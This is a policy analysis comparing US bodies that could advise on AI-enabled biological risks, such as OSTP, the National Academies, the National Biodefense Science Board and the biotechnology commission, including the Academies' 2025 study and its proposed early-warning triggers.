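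In July 2026, OSTP decided to leave most purely computational research unrestricted, and it is supposed to monitor whether AI is making such research more dangerous. Any evidence from this monitoring that the policy was too lenient would go to the office that wrote it. Honest officials might still correct the mistake, but people outside the office might not learn that they had found one.

OSTP also promotes AI in science. On 22 July, two days after the date on the policy, the office's director announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to expand the Genesis Mission, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026). The programme aims to use AI to speed up research, and biotechnology is one of its priorities. An OSTP official who wanted tighter controls on biological models could expect objections from colleagues trying to get more scientists to use them.

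The office's priorities also change with the President. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and in May he gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the DNA screening rules that the order had produced. The replacement took eighteen months, and for most of that time suppliers could not know what the government would require. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, warned that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken companies' reasons to invest in screening, and asked Congress to put the requirement into law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the next president could revise the November 2026 rules too.

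The substance of the DNA rules changed less than the timetable suggests. Both sets required researchers, as a condition of federal funding, to buy from suppliers that screen their orders, and both covered the machines that print DNA. Policy can also change within a single administration. Trump's officials began by removing obstacles to AI development, but in the spring of 2026 they accepted more government oversight of unreleased models, after a new generation of models proved able to break into computer networks.

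The usual reply to the independence objection is that officials are more likely to use advice from people close to the decision. Panjabi gives an example from the Biden White House. On the night of the Cambodian bird flu cases, the national security adviser asked whether to brief the President immediately, and Panjabi advised waiting. By contrast, officials have often taken years to act on the board's reports.

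This comparison is a little unfair to the board, because advice to wait is easy to follow and the story comes from Panjabi. When officials had to decide urgently about the bird flu papers in 2011, they accepted the board's advice within a month. They may use advice mainly because they need an answer, wherever the adviser works. OSTP has also been slow when it had to produce policy itself. Its replacement for the 2024 research policy was late, though a policy needs agreement from many agencies.

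OSTP has sought outside criticism before. In 2022 it helped to request a review from the board that covered its own January 2017 guidance on enhanced pathogens, and the board publicly criticised the oversight of research on them. It probably helped that the guidance dated from an earlier presidency. A group of federal officials might have found the same gaps, but would have had no duty to publish them.

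## Could the National Academies or another federal board do it?

The National Academies could do much of the job. They published a study of AI-enabled biology in March 2025, after the biosecurity board had stopped meeting, and are working on another. Their committees bring together suitable experts and deliberate in private, but each committee answers a single question, usually for whoever funds the study, and then disbands. The National Biodefense Science Board, another health department committee, has a mandate that fits AI threats better than the biosecurity board's, but it has done no visible work on AI and seems to have been just as inactive. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has advised Congress on the subject, but it is temporary.

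### The Academies' 2025 study

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for a study of how AI might increase biological risks and help reduce them. According to *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), the Department of Defense paid for the study. On 21 June 2024, the department and two White House offices briefed the committee in public and asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks. The committee held three public meetings between August and October, and the report came out in March 2025, about nine months after the briefing and sixteen after the order.

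President Trump had revoked the order in January, but the Academies published the study anyway. It helped that the committee had nearly finished, whereas the biosecurity board had only just received its AI charge. But the committee also didn't need a federal official to call its meetings or approve its agenda.

The Academies' boards on life sciences, computing and arms control ran the study jointly. Four of the committee's twelve members had doctorates in computer science, according to their National Academies biographies. They worked with virologists, immunologists and the chief scientific officer of Ginkgo Bioworks.

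The committee examined tools trained on biological data and asked how much they could add to three kinds of harm. According to the National Academies, it reached these conclusions:

- **Toxins.** Existing tools could already design and redesign them, perhaps in ways that DNA screening would miss. The harm would probably be local.
- **More virulent pathogens.** Tools might predict a few specific features linked to virulence. They lacked the data to do much more, and virulence depends on many interactions that are hard to model.
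- **New viruses.** No available tool could design one, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a model to do so.

The committee also found that AI helped most with ideas and designs. Someone would still have to make the toxin or virus and test it, and the tools did not necessarily make that easier.

### What later work has overtaken

The committee's conclusion about new viruses held for about six months. King and colleagues first reported their sixteen working AI-designed bacteriophages in a September 2025 preprint, before the paper of August 2026. The team started from a natural phage, and a tiny virus of bacteria is a poor guide to viruses that infect people, but it is no longer accurate to say that no tool can design a virus. The committee's claim about data is also out of date for phages, since the model evidently learned enough from existing genomes to design working ones.

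The committee expected automated laboratories to make building and testing easier. OpenAI's work with Ginkgo's robots, published in February 2026, supports that prediction, although making one protein outside living cells is far simpler than growing a dangerous virus. The conclusion about making pathogens more virulent has probably held up best, because none of the recent phage or protein work shows that a model can make a human virus spread more easily.

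The study's scope is now a bigger problem. The National Academies says the committee left out general chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, though it considered how people might one day use them to operate specialised tools. By November 2026, OpenAI's general models were designing proteins themselves. A new study with the same scope would leave out these models and the chatbot safeguards that officials asked the biosecurity board to consider.

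### An early-warning system

The committee's main proposal on risk was an "if-then" strategy, which it wanted the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute to develop. A model cannot easily learn a biological relationship until somebody has collected good data on it, so the committee treated new datasets as an early sign of new abilities. Its examples include these:

1. If scientists establish clear links between viral sequences and virulence, test whether AI models can predict or design virulence.
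2. If a model can work out from sequence data how a pathogen spreads or causes disease, watch for attempts to modify existing pathogens.
3. If a model can "predictably generate" a new virus that can replicate, assess the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon.

This is a sensible way to advise on a fast-moving technology, because nobody has to guess when each ability will arrive, but somebody has to keep checking whether the conditions have been met. The committee had finished its work by the time the phages arguably met the third condition. Whether they did is debatable because only about one in eighteen of the tested designs worked, and the recommendation does not define "predictably". Panjabi was still calling for triggers of this kind after the White House accord of September 2026, which suggests the government had not adopted them.

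In its other six recommendations, which are mostly about investment, the committee calls for research on infectious agents, AI-designed vaccines and drugs, a partnership with industry that officials could activate in an emergency, and large public datasets for training biological models. These aims can conflict with the early-warning system. A public dataset linking viral sequences to virulence would help vaccine developers, but it would also meet the committee's first condition for concern.

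### The study now under way

The Academies' current study is closer to the biosecurity board's AI charge. Its main subject is how to develop vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures against threats designed with AI. But the Academies have also asked the committee to consider large language models, gaps in oversight, and guidance for developers on preventing misuse.

The sponsor is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), the vaccine funder whose AI lead sat on the biosecurity board's working group. A private study can therefore go ahead without a request from a federal agency. CEPI has an interest in the findings, since a report recommending more spending on countermeasures would support its work.

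The fifteen members come from several countries, including India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea. According to the National Academies, one member, Samantha Arnett, investigates possible misuse of OpenAI's models for biological and other weapons. Few outsiders could know as much about what suspicious users ask. Another member, Elizabeth Cameron, is a principal investigator on a CEPI contract, which her published biography discloses. She also contributed to the Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues.

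The committee held its second meeting on 29 May 2026, two days before the National Academies stopped taking public comments on its provisional membership. According to the National Academies, the committee had reached its fifth meeting by 10 August, and that meeting included a half-hour public session on CEPI's strategy. The committee is working faster than the biosecurity board, but its study is still in progress, according to the project page.

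### Private deliberation, public evidence

The Academies' committees do not have to follow most of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Under a separate section in the U.S. Code (2024), a federal agency that commissions a study cannot use the advice unless the Academies meet certain conditions:

- No agency or federal officer may manage or control the committee.
- The Academies must publish the members' names and short biographies, and let the public comment on the appointments.
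- They must try to avoid conflicts of interest, and disclose any that they consider unavoidable.
- Meetings at which outsiders give evidence must be open, and the outsiders' papers available, unless a freedom-of-information exemption applies.
- After a closed meeting, the Academies must publish a brief summary of who attended, which topics they discussed and what materials they received.
- The final report must be public. If part of it is exempt from disclosure, the Academies must publish a shorter version without that part.

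These conditions apply to studies under an agreement with a federal agency, so they would not strictly bind the CEPI study. The Academies seem to be following much the same procedure anyway.

A National Academies committee can discuss in private how someone might restore a dangerous ability that developers had removed from a genome model, without asking a cabinet secretary to find a legal ground for closing the meeting. Members can also keep what they already know confidential, which is a good reason to appoint people who have tested unreleased models.

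The arrangement is less useful if the information comes from someone outside the committee. The exemptions are the same ones that cause problems for the biosecurity board, so an unclassified method from a university may not qualify. But the Academies decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, while health officials decide for the board.

Private deliberation also makes it harder to see how members reached their conclusions. The biosecurity board published the reasons for its 12–6 split over bird flu research. Readers of the Academies' 2025 consensus study cannot easily tell whether its computer scientists and virologists disagreed about how soon AI would design a virus.

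### A report, and then what?

Most studies need a sponsor to pay for them, and the sponsor's interests influence the question. The Defense Department's study left out chatbots, and CEPI's concentrates on countermeasures. An administration that didn't want advice on its July 2026 research policy could choose not to commission a study of it.

One exception came in 2025, when the Academies used their own money to review the evidence on greenhouse gases and published the review about six weeks after announcing it. They could do the same for AI-enabled biology. But while the climate committee could draw on decades of published research, a committee on AI might need unpublished test results that companies would have no duty to provide.

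The committee's work also normally ends with the report, though the Academies continue to address the subject in other ways. Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026) carried a notice of their conference on how to evaluate AI for the life sciences. But a conference has no mandate to check whether a new model has met one of the 2025 committee's conditions.

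A longer contract could solve much of this. An agency or foundation might pay for one committee to serve three years and publish a short update every six months. The members would not have to start again for each update, and the Academies could replace those whose knowledge of AI had gone out of date. Such a committee would still have no guaranteed audience in government. The biosecurity board, by contrast, has official members from eight departments and offices, who could take its advice back to their agencies.

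### The National Biodefense Science Board

The National Biodefense Science Board is easy to confuse with the biosecurity board because their names are similar and both advise the health secretary. ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, runs the biodefense board. Congress created it in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, and the department chartered it in 2007, according to ASPR's *About the National Biodefense Science Board*.

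Its mandate is broader in the way that matters most for AI, because it doesn't depend on who funded the work or whether the work is research at all. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, it must advise on present and future chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological agents, "whether naturally occurring, accidental, or deliberate", and on what advances in biotechnology mean for such threats.

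If testers found that a company's chatbot could guide an untrained person through making a toxin, the biosecurity board would have to explain how this related to the oversight of biomedical research. The biodefense board could take it up as a biological or chemical threat. But the biodefense board would be a less natural choice for other parts of the 2024 charge, such as criteria for scientific publication.

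The law also gives this board somewhat more control over its work. It may hold hearings and take testimony as it "considers advisable", and it must meet at least twice a year. But the secretary calls its meetings, so its members probably could not start an inquiry against the secretary's wishes. ASPR estimates that the board needs 1.6 staff years of support, eight times the biosecurity board's allowance, at a total cost of about $203,000 a year. Congress has authorised up to $1 million a year, which could pay for more technical staff if Congress appropriated it.

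The thirteen voting seats suit public health emergencies better than AI:

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 4 | Drug, biotechnology and medical device industries |
| 4 | Universities |
| 1 | A practising health professional |
| 1 | Someone from a health consumers' organisation |
| 1 | A specialist in children's health |
| 1 | A state, tribal, territorial or local health official |
| 1 | The secretary's choice |

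A secretary could put machine-learning researchers in some of the university seats and an AI specialist from a biotechnology company in another, but there is little sign of such a plan. ASPR's October 2026 call for members, *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation's Health Preparedness*, mentions biotechnology and genetic engineering but not AI. The department had advertised seven vacancies two years earlier (ASPR, 2024). ASPR's *National Biodefense Science Board Members* page lists fourteen people, most of them physicians, for thirteen seats, so the present membership is unclear.

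The National Biodefense Science Board's recent work has been on subjects other than AI. In November 2023, members approved advice on COVID-19 vaccines and drugs and on training health workers, according to the board's *Public Meeting Summary* (2023). AI does not appear in the summary.

ASPR's *National Biodefense Science Board Meetings* page lists archived materials for 2019 to 2024 but no later or upcoming meetings. If the page is complete, the board has since missed its legal minimum of two meetings a year. A similar minimum for the biosecurity board might therefore achieve less than its supporters hope. However, Secretary Kennedy signed a new charter for the biodefense board in August 2026, and a call for members followed ten weeks later, so the department may be preparing to use the board again.

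Its openness rules would be no easier for companies. It works under the same federal act as the biosecurity board, and its charter requires members to approve a working group's findings at a public meeting.

### The commission on emerging biotechnology

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to review how biotechnology and related technologies would affect national defence, according to the Center for Health Security (2024). The commission issued an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, due a year later, in April 2025.

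Its main biosecurity proposal was the Commerce Department regulator, and AI was only a small part of that plan. The plan deals more with DNA sequences and data security than with how developers should test chatbots or restrict access to models.

Some of the commission's members are lawmakers who can turn its advice into bills, which is an unusual advantage. Members introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act in both chambers in April 2025, according to the National Academies. But lawmakers also have to consider their constituents, parties and local industries, so they are not as independent as an outside scientist might be.

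On the six points of comparison, the three bodies look like this:

| | National Academies | National Biodefense Science Board | Biotechnology commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach over AI | Whatever the study's terms cover, including companies | Good on threats, weaker on research practice | Broad, with an emphasis on defence and competition |
| Control of agenda | Can choose a topic, but usually needs a sponsor | Secretary calls the meetings | Congress set the task |
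| AI expertise | Strong, and chosen for each study | No reserved seat | Some |
| Speed | Nine months from briefing to report in 2025 | Untested on AI | Years for a full review |
| Sensitive information | Private deliberation, but limits on outsiders' papers | Same act as the biosecurity board | Outside the act if it counts as part of Congress |
| Independence | Strong from agencies; sponsors and members can have interests | Secretary appoints; industry has four seats | Strong from the President, weaker from politics |

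Some specialists have served on more than one of these bodies. Michael Imperiale and Alex John London went from the biosecurity board to Academies committees, and Alexander Titus served on the 2025 study and the biotechnology commission. Any of these bodies would probably recruit from the same small group of specialists, so choosing between them would affect how the advisers could work more than who they were.
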